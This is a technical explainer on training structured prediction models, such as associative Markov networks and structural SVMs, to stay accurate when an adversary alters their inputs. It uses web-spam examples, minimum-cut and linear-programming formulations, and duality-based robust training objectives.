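# Training structured prediction models against worst-case changes to their inputs

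## What is structured prediction, and what can an adversary do to its input?

Structured prediction is the branch of machine learning that predicts outputs made of many interdependent parts. An ordinary classifier might give an email a single label, while a structured predictor might tag every word in a sentence with its part of speech, or label every pixel in an image (image segmentation). It chooses all the labels jointly because each one carries information about the others. For example, the word after "the" is rarely a verb, and neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. Such models are common in language processing, computer vision and computational biology. Some are used where people profit from misleading them, such as in search engines and online auctions, and there is a small body of research on training them to predict well even after an adversary has altered the input.

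Web spam is a standard example in this literature. A search engine operator needs to find the spam in a collection of pages. Each page has attributes, such as its words, and the pages link to one another. Linked pages tend to be alike, so a doubtful page with links to a dozen known spam pages is probably spam too. Torkamani (2013), in *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, uses web spam as a motivating example of collective classification, which means labelling all the objects in a network at once from their attributes and relationships. Taskar, Guestrin and Koller, in *Max-Margin Markov Networks*, objected that labelling each object independently, as a standard classifier does, loses much useful information.

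Joint labelling is difficult because there are so many possible outputs. With two labels and N pages there are 2^N labellings, so a collection of only 100 pages has more than 10^30. That is too many to list, so most of the technical work in the field goes into finding methods that don't require listing them.

### Scoring a labelling

Call the input x and a candidate output y. One could treat every possible y as a class of its own and train a classifier with that many classes. Joachims, Hofmann and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting Structured Objects with Support Vector Machines*, start from this idea and explain why it fails as it stands: with separate weights for every class there would be far more parameters than data, and nothing learned about one parse tree would carry over to another. Their remedy is a joint feature vector φ(x,y), a list of numbers computed from the input and the candidate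 output together. In parsing, φ can count how often each grammar rule occurs in the tree. In the web case it can count how many pages contain "casino" and have the label spam in y. The model has one weight per feature, and the score of an output is the weighted sum w·φ(x,y). The prediction is the output with the highest score:

$$h_w(x)=\arg\max_{y\in\mathcal{Y}}\; w\cdot\varphi(x,y)$$

Here 𝒴 is the set of all possible outputs. The number of weights depends only on the number of features, however large 𝒴 is, and the model can score an output that never occurred in the training data.

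For networks of linked objects, the model that matters most here is the associative Markov network (AMN), which Taskar, Chatalbashev and Koller, in *Learning Associative Markov Networks* (2004), introduced as a tractable subclass of a much harder family. Let x_ij be 1 if page i has attribute j and 0 otherwise. Let y_i^k be 1 if page i gets label k and 0 otherwise, and let E be the set of linked pairs. In the simple version that Torkamani uses, the score is

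$$w\cdot\varphi(x,y)=\sum_{i,j,k} w_j^k\,x_{ij}\,y_i^k\;+\sum_{(i,l)\in E,\;k} w_e^k\,y_i^k\,y_l^k$$

The attribute weight w_j^k measures how strongly attribute j indicates label k. The link weight w_e^k is added to a labelling's score for each link whose ends both have label k. A link between pages with different labels adds nothing. Link weights cannot be negative, so a link can only raise the score when its ends have the same label, which is what "associative" means. The model would therefore not suit a graph of sales, where sellers link mainly to buyers.

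The "Markov network" in the name comes from a probabilistic reading of the scores. Dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials over all labellings gives a probability for each labelling given x. The highest-scoring labelling is also the most probable, since the exponential is increasing and the divisor is the same for every y. Max-margin training does not use these probabilities.

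Torkamani also requires the attribute weights to be non-negative, which doesn't limit the predictions the model can make. Each page has exactly one label, so adding the same constant to an attribute's weight for every label raises the score of every labelling by the same amount. A word that counts against spam can therefore have a positive weight for "legitimate" instead of a negative weight for spam, without changing any prediction. This does change the size of the weight vector, and so the penalty that training puts on it.

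A toy network of three pages illustrates this. Page A contains "casino", which has weight 3 for spam. Pages B and C each contain "contact", which has weight 1 for legitimate. A links to B and to C, and each link adds 2 to the score when its two pages have the same label, whether spam or legitimate. All three pages are in fact spam. The table below gives the score of each labelling, and its last column gives the scores after someone deletes "casino" from page A. B and C are interchangeable, so six rows cover all eight labellings.

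| Labels of A, B, C | Wrong labels | Score | Score without "casino" on A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| spam, spam, spam | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| spam, spam, legitimate | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| spam, legitimate, legitimate | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| legitimate, spam, spam | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| legitimate, legitimate, spam | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| legitimate, legitimate, legitimate | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The model correctly predicts spam for all three original pages. A classifier with the same attribute weights but no links would get B and C wrong, because "contact" would be its only evidence about them.

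### Training by margin

Training needs a measure of how bad a wrong output is. For labellings the usual choice is the Hamming distance, the number of objects with the wrong label. Write ŷ for the true labelling (the hat marks the truth here, not a prediction). With N objects the distance is

$$\Delta(y,\hat y)=N-\sum_{i,k} y_i^k\,\hat y_i^k$$

Minimising the Hamming distance of the predictions directly is hard, because the count stays flat as the weights move and then jumps when a different labelling takes the lead. Structural SVMs minimise a substitute, the structured hinge loss:

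$$\ell(w;x,\hat y)=\max_{y\in\mathcal{Y}}\;\big[\,w\cdot\varphi(x,y)-w\cdot\varphi(x,\hat y)+\Delta(y,\hat y)\,\big]$$

For fixed y the bracket is linear in w, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, so every local minimum of this loss is a global minimum. The loss is never negative, because the bracket is zero when y = ŷ. It is also never smaller than the number of errors in the predicted labelling. That labelling scores at least as high as the truth, so when y is the predicted labelling, the bracket is at least its distance from the truth, and the maximum over y is at least as large.

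The loss can be positive even when the prediction is right, because the true labelling must outscore each alternative by a margin that grows with the number of wrong labels in that alternative. In the toy network, the all-legitimate labelling has three wrong labels, so the loss is zero only if its score is at least 3 below the true labelling's. Its score is 6 and the true labelling's is 7, so the loss is 6 − 7 + 3 = 2. For a labelling with one wrong label, a gap of 1 would be enough.

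Finding the y that attains the maximum is called loss-augmented inference. For the Hamming distance, the ordinary prediction algorithm can do this with a small change to its input. The distance is a sum over pages that counts 1 for each wrong label, so one can add 1 to a page's attribute evidence for every wrong label and then run the algorithm as usual. Joachims and colleagues observe that the prediction algorithm can often be adapted in this way for other structures too.

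A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier whose training keeps a margin between the right answer and the wrong ones while keeping the weights small. The structural SVM does the same with structured outputs. Joachims, Finley and Yu, in *Cutting-Plane Training of Structural SVMs*, give a form with one slack variable ξ, a single number that absorbs all violations of the margin. For n training examples (x_t, ŷ_t) it reads

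$$\min_{w,\;\xi\ge 0}\;\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\,\xi$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n} w\cdot\big[\varphi(x_t,\hat y_t)-\varphi(x_t,y_t)\big]\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Delta(y_t,\hat y_t)-\xi\quad\text{for all }(y_1,\dots,y_n)\in\mathcal{Y}^n$$

The constant C sets how heavily violations are penalized relative to large weights. For a given w, the smallest ξ that satisfies all the constraints is the average structured hinge loss over the training examples. An older form gives each example its own slack variable. Joachims, Finley and Yu prove that the two forms have the same solutions, because the sum splits by example and so the worst y_t for one example does not depend on the choice for any other. If the training data are a single network of pages, as they can be in collective classification, then n = 1 and the averages disappear.

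The program minimises a convex quadratic function under linear constraints, so it is a convex quadratic program. Such programs are normally easy to solve, but this one is difficult because it has a constraint for every combination of labellings.

The hinge loss has a weakness that no amount of computing removes. Fathony, Rezaei and colleagues (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Graphical Models*, point out that for some data distributions SVM training misses the predictor with the lowest expected loss, even with access to the true distribution and rich enough features. This can happen when no label has a majority for a given input. The structured hinge loss bounds the errors from above, so a low value still guarantees few errors on the examples where it is measured, but the weights with the lowest hinge loss don't always make the fewest errors.

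### Prediction as a minimum cut

For an AMN with two labels, prediction reduces to finding a minimum cut in a graph. The graph has two special vertices, a source and a sink, and a non-negative weight on every edge. A cut divides the vertices into a source side and a sink side, and its weight is the total weight of the edges that cross from the source side to the sink side. Maximum-flow algorithms find a cut of minimum weight in polynomial time.

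To use this, we count the rewards that a labelling forgoes instead of those it collects. The total reward on offer, for both labels of every page and both kinds of agreement on every link, is fixed. The score of a labelling is this total minus what it forgoes, so the best labelling forgoes the least. We give each page a vertex, and let the source side mean "legitimate" and the sink side "spam". The edges are as follows.

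- From the source to page i, an edge that costs what i forgoes by being spam: its attribute evidence for legitimate, plus half the legitimate bonus of each of its links.
- From page i to the sink, an edge that costs what i forgoes by being legitimate: its attribute evidence for spam, plus half the spam bonus of each of its links.
- Between two linked pages, an edge in each direction that costs half the sum of the two bonuses.

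If both ends of a link are spam, the two halves of the legitimate bonus add up to the one bonus forgone. If the ends differ, both bonuses are forgone, and the cut's weight includes half of each from the terminal edges and the other halves from the edge between the pages. In the toy network, the rewards total 13. The all-spam cut has weight 6 and the all-legitimate cut has weight 7, so subtracting each from 13 recovers the scores 7 and 6.

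The construction needs non-negative edge costs, and this is where associativity comes in. Kolmogorov and Zabih, in *What Energy Functions Can Be Minimized via Graph Cuts?* (2004), settle exactly which functions of two-valued variables allow it when every term involves at most two variables. Write E_il(a,b) for the cost of giving labels a and b to the pair i and l. A graph exists if and only if every pair satisfies

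$$E_{il}(0,0)+E_{il}(1,1)\;\le\;E_{il}(0,1)+E_{il}(1,0)$$

In an AMN, the quantity to minimise is minus the labelling's score, so the left side is minus the sum of the two link weights and the right side is zero. The condition therefore holds whenever the link weights are non-negative. The restriction to two labels also matters, because with three or more the problem is NP-hard even when every pair of neighbours with different labels gets the same penalty, so a fast exact algorithm almost certainly does not exist.

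### The same prediction as a linear program

Minimum-cut algorithms are fast, but they are awkward to place inside a training problem. Taskar, Chatalbashev and Koller write prediction as a linear program instead, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The obstacle is the product y_i^k y_l^k in the link term. They replace it with a new variable y_il^k that may exceed neither factor:

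$$\max_{y}\;\sum_{i,j,k} w_j^k\,x_{ij}\,y_i^k+\sum_{(i,l)\in E,\;k} w_e^k\,y_{il}^k$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad y_i^k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k y_i^k=1,\quad y_{il}^k\le y_i^k,\quad y_{il}^k\le y_l^k$$

Because link weights are non-negative, raising y_il^k to the smaller of y_i^k and y_l^k never lowers the objective. When y_i^k and y_l^k are 0 or 1, the smaller of the two equals their product, so the program still matches the model. With a negative link weight, the maximisation would push y_il^k down, and the program would no longer match the model.

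The program is a relaxation, so it also allows fractional values, such as a page that is 0.6 spam and 0.4 legitimate. With two labels, it still finds the best score, because some optimal solution is always integral (all its values are 0 or 1). To show this, let p_i be the spam value of page i in any fractional solution. We draw a single threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and label as spam every page whose p_i exceeds it. Page i then becomes spam with probability p_i. Two linked pages i and l both become spam with probability equal to the smaller of p_i and p_l, and both become legitimate with probability equal to the smaller of 1 − p_i and 1 − p_l. These probabilities are the largest values the link variables could take in the fractional solution. The expected score of the random labelling is therefore at least the fractional optimum, so at least one threshold gives an integral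 labelling that is just as good. A single threshold is not enough with more than two labels, and the program may then return a fractional answer, whose value is only an upper bound on the best score.

For a network of 100 pages and 300 links, the linear program has 800 variables, while the number of possible labellings is about 10^30. The Hamming distance is linear in y, so adding it to the objective gives a linear program for loss-augmented inference too, and the random-threshold argument still applies. For this model, one small linear program can therefore replace the exponentially many constraints of the structural SVM.

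### Why the pages cannot be defended one by one

In the last column of the toy table, deleting one word from page A lowers the score of the true labelling from 7 to 4 and leaves the all-legitimate labelling at 6. The prediction therefore flips on all three pages, even though B and C are unchanged, and the hinge loss rises from 2 to 5. In a model without links, the same deletion could change only the label of A.

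Without links, the loss splits into one term per page, each depending only on that page's attributes. A defender can then find the worst change to each page separately, and a limit on the total number of changes adds only the question of how to divide them among the pages. Earlier robust training methods, such as Globerson and Roweis's 2006 method for classifiers that lose some of their features at test time, dealt with separate instances. Torkamani notes that collective classification breaks the assumption behind these methods, because a page's label also depends on its neighbours' labels. In the toy network, the defender can't learn whether page B is safe by inspecting B alone, because the change that threatens it is made to page A. In a larger network, that change could be several links away. The adversary's best choice of changes and the worst labelling depend on each other, so a defender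 has to search over both together.

Links can also protect a label from attack. Suppose that B and C contained "casino" instead of "contact". Deleting "casino" from A would leave A with no attribute evidence for either label, but all-spam would still score 10, while the best labelling with A as legitimate would score 6, so A's links to its neighbours would keep it labelled as spam. Whether joint prediction makes a model easier or harder to attack depends on which items have the evidence and how large the link weights are relative to it. Training controls the weights, so it makes sense to account for the adversary during training.

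### The adversary's powers

The learner first trains the model and fixes w. The adversary, who knows w, then changes the input at test time, within stated limits, and the model predicts from the changed input. In Torkamani's setting, the adversary may switch at most D binary attributes across the whole network, and may make all of these changes on one well-connected page. The true labels don't change, since a spam page that loses a suspicious word is still spam. The adversary tries to make the structured hinge loss as large as possible, and robust training minimises that worst-case value, called the robust loss.

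This worst-case adversary is harsher than a real spammer in two ways. It causes whichever error raises the loss most, while a real spammer wants spam to pass as legitimate and has little interest in the reverse. It also knows the model's weights, which real spammers do not. Torkamani acknowledges this second difference in *Adversarial Structured Output Prediction* (2014), where he says that spammers facing a search engine would have to infer the parameters by probing it. But secrecy may give limited protection, since his later thesis, *Robust Large Margin Approaches for Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2016), argues that an adversary who submits queries and studies the responses could come close to a perfect copy of the model. A simpler reason to assume full knowledge is that a bound on the damage from an informed adversary also covers an uninformed one with the same budget. The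 drawback is that the learner may give up accuracy to guard against attacks that nobody can find.

Some real adversaries can change links as well as attributes. When search engines began to rank pages by their incoming links, for example, spammers posted comments on unrelated blogs and message boards with links back to their own sites. An adversary who can only switch attributes cannot carry out this attack, so link changes need a different treatment.

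Several related topics use similar terms. Data poisoning corrupts the training examples so that the model learns bad weights, whereas here the training data are clean and the adversary changes inputs afterwards. In the "adversarial" method of Fathony and colleagues, the opponent chooses the distribution of the labels, subject to matching statistics of the training data, and leaves the inputs x unchanged. "Structured output" from a language model usually means text in a fixed format such as JSON, whereas structured prediction means choosing linked labels by a joint score.

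## How is the worst case written into the training objective?

An adversary who attacks a structured predictor wants wrong labels, so the natural worst case is the allowed input on which the prediction has the most errors. Let x be the original input and x̃ a changed one. The adversary chooses x̃ from the perturbation set 𝒮, which always contains x, because the adversary may leave the input alone. For fixed weights w, the most damaging input solves

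$$\max_{\tilde x\in\mathcal S}\;\Delta(y,\hat y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad y\in\arg\max_{y'\in\mathcal Y}\;w\cdot\varphi(\tilde x,y')$$

This problem has two levels, because the value of any x̃ depends on the answer to a prediction problem. Torkamani, whose 2016 thesis starts from a formulation of this kind, notes that it is intractable in general, especially when inputs and outputs take only whole-number values. Part of the difficulty is the number of possible changes. If 100 pages can each contain or lack 100 words, there are 10,000 page-word entries and more than 10^33 ways to switch ten of them. A large number of options doesn't by itself make a problem intractable, since a minimum cut finds the best of 10^30 labellings. But the error count also doesn't guide a search, because most single deletions change no label, and then one more may flip a dozen.

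### From errors to the robust loss

The thesis replaces this problem with an easier one in two steps. Neither step can lower the value, so the result is an upper bound on the damage. The first step no longer requires y to be the prediction. It is enough that y scores at least as high as the true output:

$$\max_{\tilde x\in\mathcal S,\;y\in\mathcal Y}\;\Delta(y,\hat y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\varphi(\tilde x,y)\;\ge\;w\cdot\varphi(\tilde x,\hat y)$$

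The prediction always meets this requirement, so the adversary loses no options. It gains some, because a labelling with three errors may outscore the truth while a labelling with one error scores higher still. The model would then make one error, but the new problem counts three. (Torkamani leaves the true output out of the candidates, so his version has no solution when no allowed input lets a wrong output catch up with the truth. If y may equal ŷ, the value in that case is zero.)

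The second step moves the requirement into the objective with a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

$$\max_{\tilde x\in\mathcal S,\;y\in\mathcal Y}\;\lambda\,\big[w\cdot\varphi(\tilde x,y)-w\cdot\varphi(\tilde x,\hat y)\big]+\Delta(y,\hat y)$$

The bracket is non-negative for every pair (x̃, y) that met the requirement, so the value of each such pair is at least what it was before. Pairs that failed the requirement are now allowed too, but λ is subtracted from their value for each point by which y scores below the true output.

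The learner does not have to choose λ separately. Multiplying all the weights by λ changes no prediction, so λw can take over as the weight vector. With the penalty ½‖w‖², the substitution divides the penalty by λ², and a different value of C makes up for that. Torkamani shows that the same argument works for any penalty f with f(aw) = a^α f(w) for some positive α, which includes norms and their powers. What remains is the robust loss:

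$$\ell_{\mathcal S}(w)=\max_{\tilde x\in\mathcal S}\;\max_{y\in\mathcal Y}\;\big[w\cdot\varphi(\tilde x,y)-w\cdot\varphi(\tilde x,\hat y)+\Delta(y,\hat y)\big]$$

Robust training minimises ½‖w‖² + C ℓ_𝒮(w). This is the structural SVM objective with one more maximisation in it.

The changed input appears in both scores, so the adversary can gain by raising the score of a wrong output or by lowering the score of the true one. Suppose the only words in the toy network are "casino" and "contact", and the adversary may add or delete one of them on one page. Adding "contact" to page A raises the all-legitimate score by 1, which raises the loss from 2 to 3. Deleting "casino" from A instead lowers the true labelling's score and, as before, raises the loss to 5. No other single change gives a higher loss, so the robust loss is 5 for a budget of one. It is 6 for a budget of two, and larger budgets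 don't increase it.

The robust loss is the largest hinge loss over all allowed inputs. The hinge loss on each input is at least the number of errors the model makes on it, so the robust loss is at least the number of errors on any allowed input.

The bound can be loose. In the toy network it is 5, although at most three pages can be wrong. The input with the highest hinge loss may also differ from the input with the most errors. A change that makes one page wrong by a score gap of 10 has a loss of 11, while a change that makes three pages wrong by a gap of 1 has a loss of 4. Robust training would then train the model against the first change, even though it causes fewer errors. Torkamani's simulated attackers have the same bias because they also maximise the hinge loss. He chose that loss because maximising the error rate exactly is typically NP-hard.

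### The order of play

Robust training is a Stackelberg game because the learner fixes its weights before the adversary chooses the altered input x̃. The game is zero-sum if the adversary's gain equals the learner's full objective, including the penalty on the weights. That penalty doesn't depend on x̃, so it doesn't affect the adversary's choice.

Moving first is a real disadvantage for the learner. Suppose a spam page contains "casino" and "poker", and the spammer can delete one of them. If the learner could wait for the deletion, it would put a weight of 1 on the surviving word and nothing on the other, for a penalty of ½. Because it has to commit first, it needs a weight of 1 on both words, for a penalty of 1. (This assumes that C is at least 2, so that avoiding the loss is worth the penalty.)

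The example also has no stable pair of moves. If the learner relies on one word, the spammer deletes it, and the learner then prefers the other. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. Torkamani notes that such a pair may not exist when the players cannot randomise. He describes work by Brückner and Scheffer, who guarantee an equilibrium under convexity and separability conditions on the payoffs and find it by simulating the game. He considers the Stackelberg order closer to real problems. It is also easier to work with, because the learner only has to prepare for the best response to its own weights.

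Some adversaries have goals of their own. Write u(w, x̃) for such an adversary's payoff. The learner's problem becomes

$$\min_w\;\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\,\ell(w;\tilde x^*(w),\hat y)\quad\text{where}\quad \tilde x^*(w)\in\arg\max_{\tilde x\in\mathcal S}\;u(w,\tilde x)$$

When the adversary pursues its own goal instead of maximising the learner's loss, the two maximisations don't merge into one. The objective is also generally not convex, because a tiny change in w can switch the adversary's response and make the loss jump. The robust loss is still an upper bound on the learner's loss, because the adversary always chooses one of the allowed inputs. But training with the robust loss also protects needlessly against attacks that nobody has a motive to make.

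A zero-sum objective can still represent some of an adversary's motives. For example, if spammers only want their pages to pass as legitimate, the loss Δ can count only spam pages labelled as legitimate. In 2014, Torkamani found little research that modelled an adversary's incentives directly.

### Why the objective stays convex, and where the cost lies

Teo, Globerson and colleagues, in *Convex Learning with Invariances*, had already given a more general form of this loss. They start from transformations s that change an input without changing its correct output, such as a slight rotation of a handwritten digit or the spelling "V1agra" in an email. In the notation used here, their loss is

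$$\max_{s,\;y}\;\Gamma(\hat y,y)\,\big[w\cdot\varphi(s(x),y)-w\cdot\varphi(s(x),\hat y)\big]+\Delta(y,\hat y,s)$$

The non-negative factor Γ can give some mistakes more weight than others. The distance Δ may now depend on the transformation, so that errors on an almost unreadable image can be penalized less. When Γ = 1 and Δ does not depend on s, this is the robust loss.

The set of transformations can also depend on the example, and often it must, because the bound on errors is only useful if the true output stays the same throughout the perturbation set. For example, a mirrored 8 is still an 8, but a mirrored 2 is not a 2, and a 6 rotated too far becomes a 9.

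Teo and colleagues prove that the loss is convex for any set of transformations. The argument for the ordinary hinge loss still applies, because the changed inputs only add more linear functions of w to the maximum. The set can be infinite or consist of scattered points, and it doesn't need a formula. Earlier methods that they review required the changes to fill an ellipsoid or follow a polynomial curve. The proof requires a score that is linear in the weights, so it does not cover the weights of a neural network.

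The outer problem, minimizing over the weights, is convex, so a standard solver can handle it. If x̃\* and y\* attain the maximum, then φ(x̃\*, y\*) − φ(x̃\*, ŷ) is a subgradient of the robust loss (a slope that a convex solver can use even where the function has a kink). The solver needs only the worst pair at the current weights, so almost all of the extra computation goes into finding that pair.

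That search can be hard even though the outer problem is easy. In an AMN the score is also linear in the attributes, so the hinge loss is convex in x̃. Convexity makes a function easier to minimise, but the adversary has to maximise it. Alternating between finding the worst y for the current input and the worst input for that y can fail even on a single page. Suppose a spam page contains only "casino", with weight 2 for spam. The true label outscores the wrong one by more than the required margin of 1, so the maximum over y is 0, at y = ŷ. With y = ŷ the bracket is 0 on every input, so no change to the page increases it and the search stops. Deleting "casino" would have raised the loss to 1.

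The difficulty of the inner maximisation depends on both the perturbation set and the model. For handwritten digits, Teo and colleagues use 20 transformations, such as small shifts and rotations, so a program can try each one. In their spam experiment, the adversary can multiply the counts of up to K words by a factor between l and u. The number of possible changes is enormous, but each word contributes separately to a linear filter's score, so a program can find the worst case by ranking the words by the damage each could do and choosing the top K. This takes on the order of d log d steps for d words. On the test emails from a 2006 spam-filtering competition, training against this adversary, with K = 10 and factors from 0.5 to 8, raised accuracy from 74.75% to 83.71%. Training against an adversary that could only delete words gave 81.73%.

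This approach can be practical even when there are exponentially many possible changes. The spam experiment has that many and its exact search is fast, so Torkamani's objection that the approach is impractical in such cases is too strong as a general statement. But both of these experiments predict a single label per item. With linked labels the ranking no longer works, because the harm from deleting "casino" on page A depends on which labelling of the whole network the deletion is meant to help. The input is also often much larger than the output. In Torkamani's example of 1,000 web pages, the model predicts 1,000 labels but the adversary could add or remove any of 1,000,000 hyperlinks. His convex method for AMNs avoids a separate search by using auxiliary variables and duality to put the whole inner problem into the training program.

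### Choosing the perturbation set

The robust loss protects only against the changes in 𝒮, so knowledge of the adversary is used to choose 𝒮. For binary attributes, let d_i be the number of page i's attributes that the adversary changes. Then d_i = Σ_j (x̃_ij + x_ij − 2x_ij x̃_ij), which is linear in x̃ because x is known. The table lists the main options for 𝒮.

| Limit on the adversary | Condition | What it assumes |
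| --- | --- | --- |
| Global budget | Σ_i d_i ≤ D | Every switch costs the same, and the adversary can put all of them on one page |
| Budget per page | d_i ≤ D_i for each page i | Effort saved on one page is of no use on another |
| Fixed pages | d_i = 0 for legitimate pages | The adversary controls only its own pages |
| Norm ball | ‖x̃ − x‖_p ≤ B | The size of a change is what limits the adversary |
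| Price per change | No limit, but c·Σ_i d_i comes off the loss | The adversary can always pay for one more change |

A learner can combine these limits. Torkamani suggests separate budgets for a page's title and its body, for example. A global budget is the more cautious choice when the totals are equal. Budgets of 5 on each of 100 pages allow 500 switches, and a global budget of 500 allows the same attacks and also ones that rewrite a few pages completely. Holding the legitimate pages fixed requires their true labels, which the learner has during training. The assumption that these pages don't change fails if spammers can write on them, as they do in comment sections.

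Norm balls suit numerical attributes. With p = 1, B limits the total size of the changes, which for binary attributes is the same as a global budget. With p = ∞, each attribute may change by up to B regardless of the others. This is reasonable for pixel noise but makes little sense for binary attributes, because a B below 1 allows no switches and a B of 1 allows all of them.

A penalty for each switch bounds the loss from attacks of every size, while a budget of D switches gives no direct bound on an attack with D + 1. In the toy network with a penalty of c = 2, the adversary's best move is to delete "casino", which causes a hinge loss of 5 and so has a net value of 5 − 2 = 3. Since no attack has a higher net value, an attack with m switches can cause a hinge loss of at most 3 + 2m, a bound that rises by 2 with each switch.

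Torkamani points out that the adversary's true costs and limits are rarely known in advance, so the budget is often wrong. In an AMN, switching an attribute on one page changes the bracket by at most the gap between that attribute's weights for two labels. If the budget is too small by m switches, the robust loss therefore rises by at most m times the largest such gap. In the toy network the largest gap is 3, for "casino", and the first deletion raises the loss by exactly 3. So an underestimate can raise the loss most in models that put large weights on a few attributes.

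A budget that is too large makes the learner give useful attributes too little weight. If the adversary can switch every attribute, the best choice is to give the attributes no weight. Torkamani tested a milder case. He chose his method's settings on validation data in which the attacker could switch a number of attributes equal to 20% of those in the data, then tested on unchanged data. Compared with settings chosen for no attack, the error rate rose by less than 1% on two datasets and fell slightly on a third. The training budget D was one of the settings chosen this way, so it was not necessarily 20%, and fixing it at 20% might have raised the error more.

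The learner can also estimate the perturbation set from data. Torkamani proposes pairing each outlier in the training set with the ordinary example most similar to it and treating the differences as directions in which inputs tend to move. This works to the extent that future attacks resemble past outliers, and an inventive adversary has good reason to make them different.

### Guarantees for new inputs

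The robust loss bounds errors on changed versions of the training inputs. Users also want to know how often the model will fail on changed versions of new inputs. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that the model fails on a new data point under at least one allowed change. The bounds need no test data or knowledge of the distribution. They depend on the number of training points that fail under some change or lie exactly on the boundary of failing. As the total number of training points N grows, the bounds approach that number divided by N.

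The perturbation set used in training can differ from the one used to calculate the risk. A user who is unsure of the budget can therefore train once and compute the risk under several larger budgets. In an example with 1,350 measurements from test flights of a scale-model aircraft, the upper bound on the risk under attack was 12.0% for ordinary training and 2.93% for robust training, but the robust model's prediction intervals were 18% wider.

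These results are for regression, but Campi and colleagues prove a general version for convex programs with slack variables, and a robust structural SVM with one slack variable per example has nearly the right form. The theorem also assumes that, for every choice of weights, the probability of landing exactly on the boundary is zero. Structured outputs with binary attributes break this assumption because their scores take discrete values and can fall exactly on the margin. Campi and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is harder to satisfy with finite label sets. They expect a workaround from the non-adversarial theory to carry over but do not prove that it does.

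Another problem for collective classification is that the theorem requires independent data points. A collection of separate sentences or images can contain thousands of them, but a web graph whose pages all link together is a single data point, which is too few to give a useful bound.

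## How does the nested problem become one convex program?

The robust loss is convex in the weights, but its formula contains a maximisation over changed inputs and labellings, and standard solvers do not accept a maximisation inside a constraint. Linear programming duality lets us replace a linear maximisation with its dual, a linear minimisation with the same optimal value, which can be combined with the learner's minimisation over the weights. Globerson and Roweis (2006) did this in *Nightmare at Test Time* for a classifier that labels each example separately, where the algebra is short.

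### Surviving the deletion of K features

Globerson and Roweis wanted classifiers that do not rely too heavily on any single feature. Pixels in a camera can die, and a word like "hurricane" may indicate spam in the training emails and then disappear from later ones. They therefore let the adversary set K features of each example to zero, choosing different features for each example.

Take one example with features x_j and a label t that is +1 or −1. The classifier predicts the sign of w·x, its margin on the example is t w·x, and its hinge loss is 1 minus the margin, or zero if that is negative. The margin is a sum of contributions c_j = t w_j x_j, one per feature, and deleting feature j subtracts c_j from it. The worst deletion therefore removes the K largest contributions. Let a_j be 1 if the adversary deletes feature j and 0 otherwise. The damage to the margin is

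$$\max_{a}\;\sum_j c_j\,a_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le a_j\le 1,\quad \sum_j a_j=K$$

This program also permits fractional deletions, but they give the adversary no advantage. Moving part of a deletion from a smaller contribution to a larger one never reduces the damage, so deleting the K largest contributions in full is always optimal.

The dual has a price μ for each deletion and an excess v_j for each feature:

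$$\min_{\mu,\,v}\;K\mu+\sum_j v_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu+v_j\ge c_j,\quad v_j\ge 0$$

Any μ and v that satisfy these constraints give an upper bound on the damage. Deleting feature j does damage c_j, which is at most μ + v_j, so K deletions do at most Kμ plus the sum of all the v_j. The dual minimizes this bound. For a given μ, the best v_j is the amount by which c_j exceeds μ, or zero if it doesn't.

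Suppose the contributions are 3, 2 and 1. One deletion costs 3, and two cost 3 + 2 = 5. The dual gives these values:

| Price μ | Sum of excesses | Bound for one deletion | Bound for two deletions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The lowest bounds are 3 and 5, which equal the most that one and two deletions can remove. Any value of the dual variable between the smallest contribution deleted and the largest one kept is optimal. That range is 2 to 3 for one deletion and 1 to 2 for two.

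The dual matters because the learner has to choose w. In the maximisation, the unknown weights multiply the unknown deletions. In the dual, the weights appear only in the constraint μ + v_j ≥ t w_j x_j, which is linear because t and x_j are known. The nesting disappears too. For a slack variable to be at least a maximum, it must be at least as large as the damage from every possible deletion. For it to be at least a minimum, one suitable choice of μ and v is enough, and the solver can look for that choice while it looks for w. With an index i for the examples, the whole training problem is

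$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\mu,\,v}\;\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i \xi_i$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \xi_i\ge 1-t_i\,w\cdot x_i+K\mu_i+\sum_j v_{ij},\quad \mu_i+v_{ij}\ge t_i\,w_j\,x_{ij},\quad \xi_i,\,v_{ij}\ge 0$$

This is a convex quadratic program. It favours weights that spread the evidence evenly. Contributions of 3, 2 and 1 give the same margin of 6 as contributions of 2, 2 and 2, but deleting the two largest leaves a margin of 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

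Globerson and Roweis describe K as a maximum, but in their program the adversary deletes exactly K features. Letting the adversary stop earlier only adds the constraint that μ can't be negative. The two versions differ only when fewer than K features contribute zero or more. This is unusual in text, because each word missing from an email contributes zero, so the adversary can "delete" it without effect. The adversary cannot delete the constant feature that serves as the classifier's bias term.

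In a test with 20 features, the rule that generated the labels gave the first feature a weight of 5 and each of the others −2. Globerson and Roweis trained with K = 1 and then deleted the first feature from test examples with increasing probability. An ordinary SVM's error rose, while the robust classifier's stayed roughly constant. On handwritten digits with K = 50, the worst deletions were easy to interpret. For example, they removed the pixels that distinguished a five from a three, leaving an image that looked much like a three.

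With n examples and d features, the robust program has on the order of nd variables, compared with n + d for an ordinary SVM. Each constraint involves at most about d of them, and Globerson and Roweis considered the program feasible for about 1,000 examples with 1,000 features. Teo and colleagues estimated that the MNIST collection of handwritten digits would require 10^7 variables and judged the program impractical at that size, so they kept the search for the worst change outside the training program.

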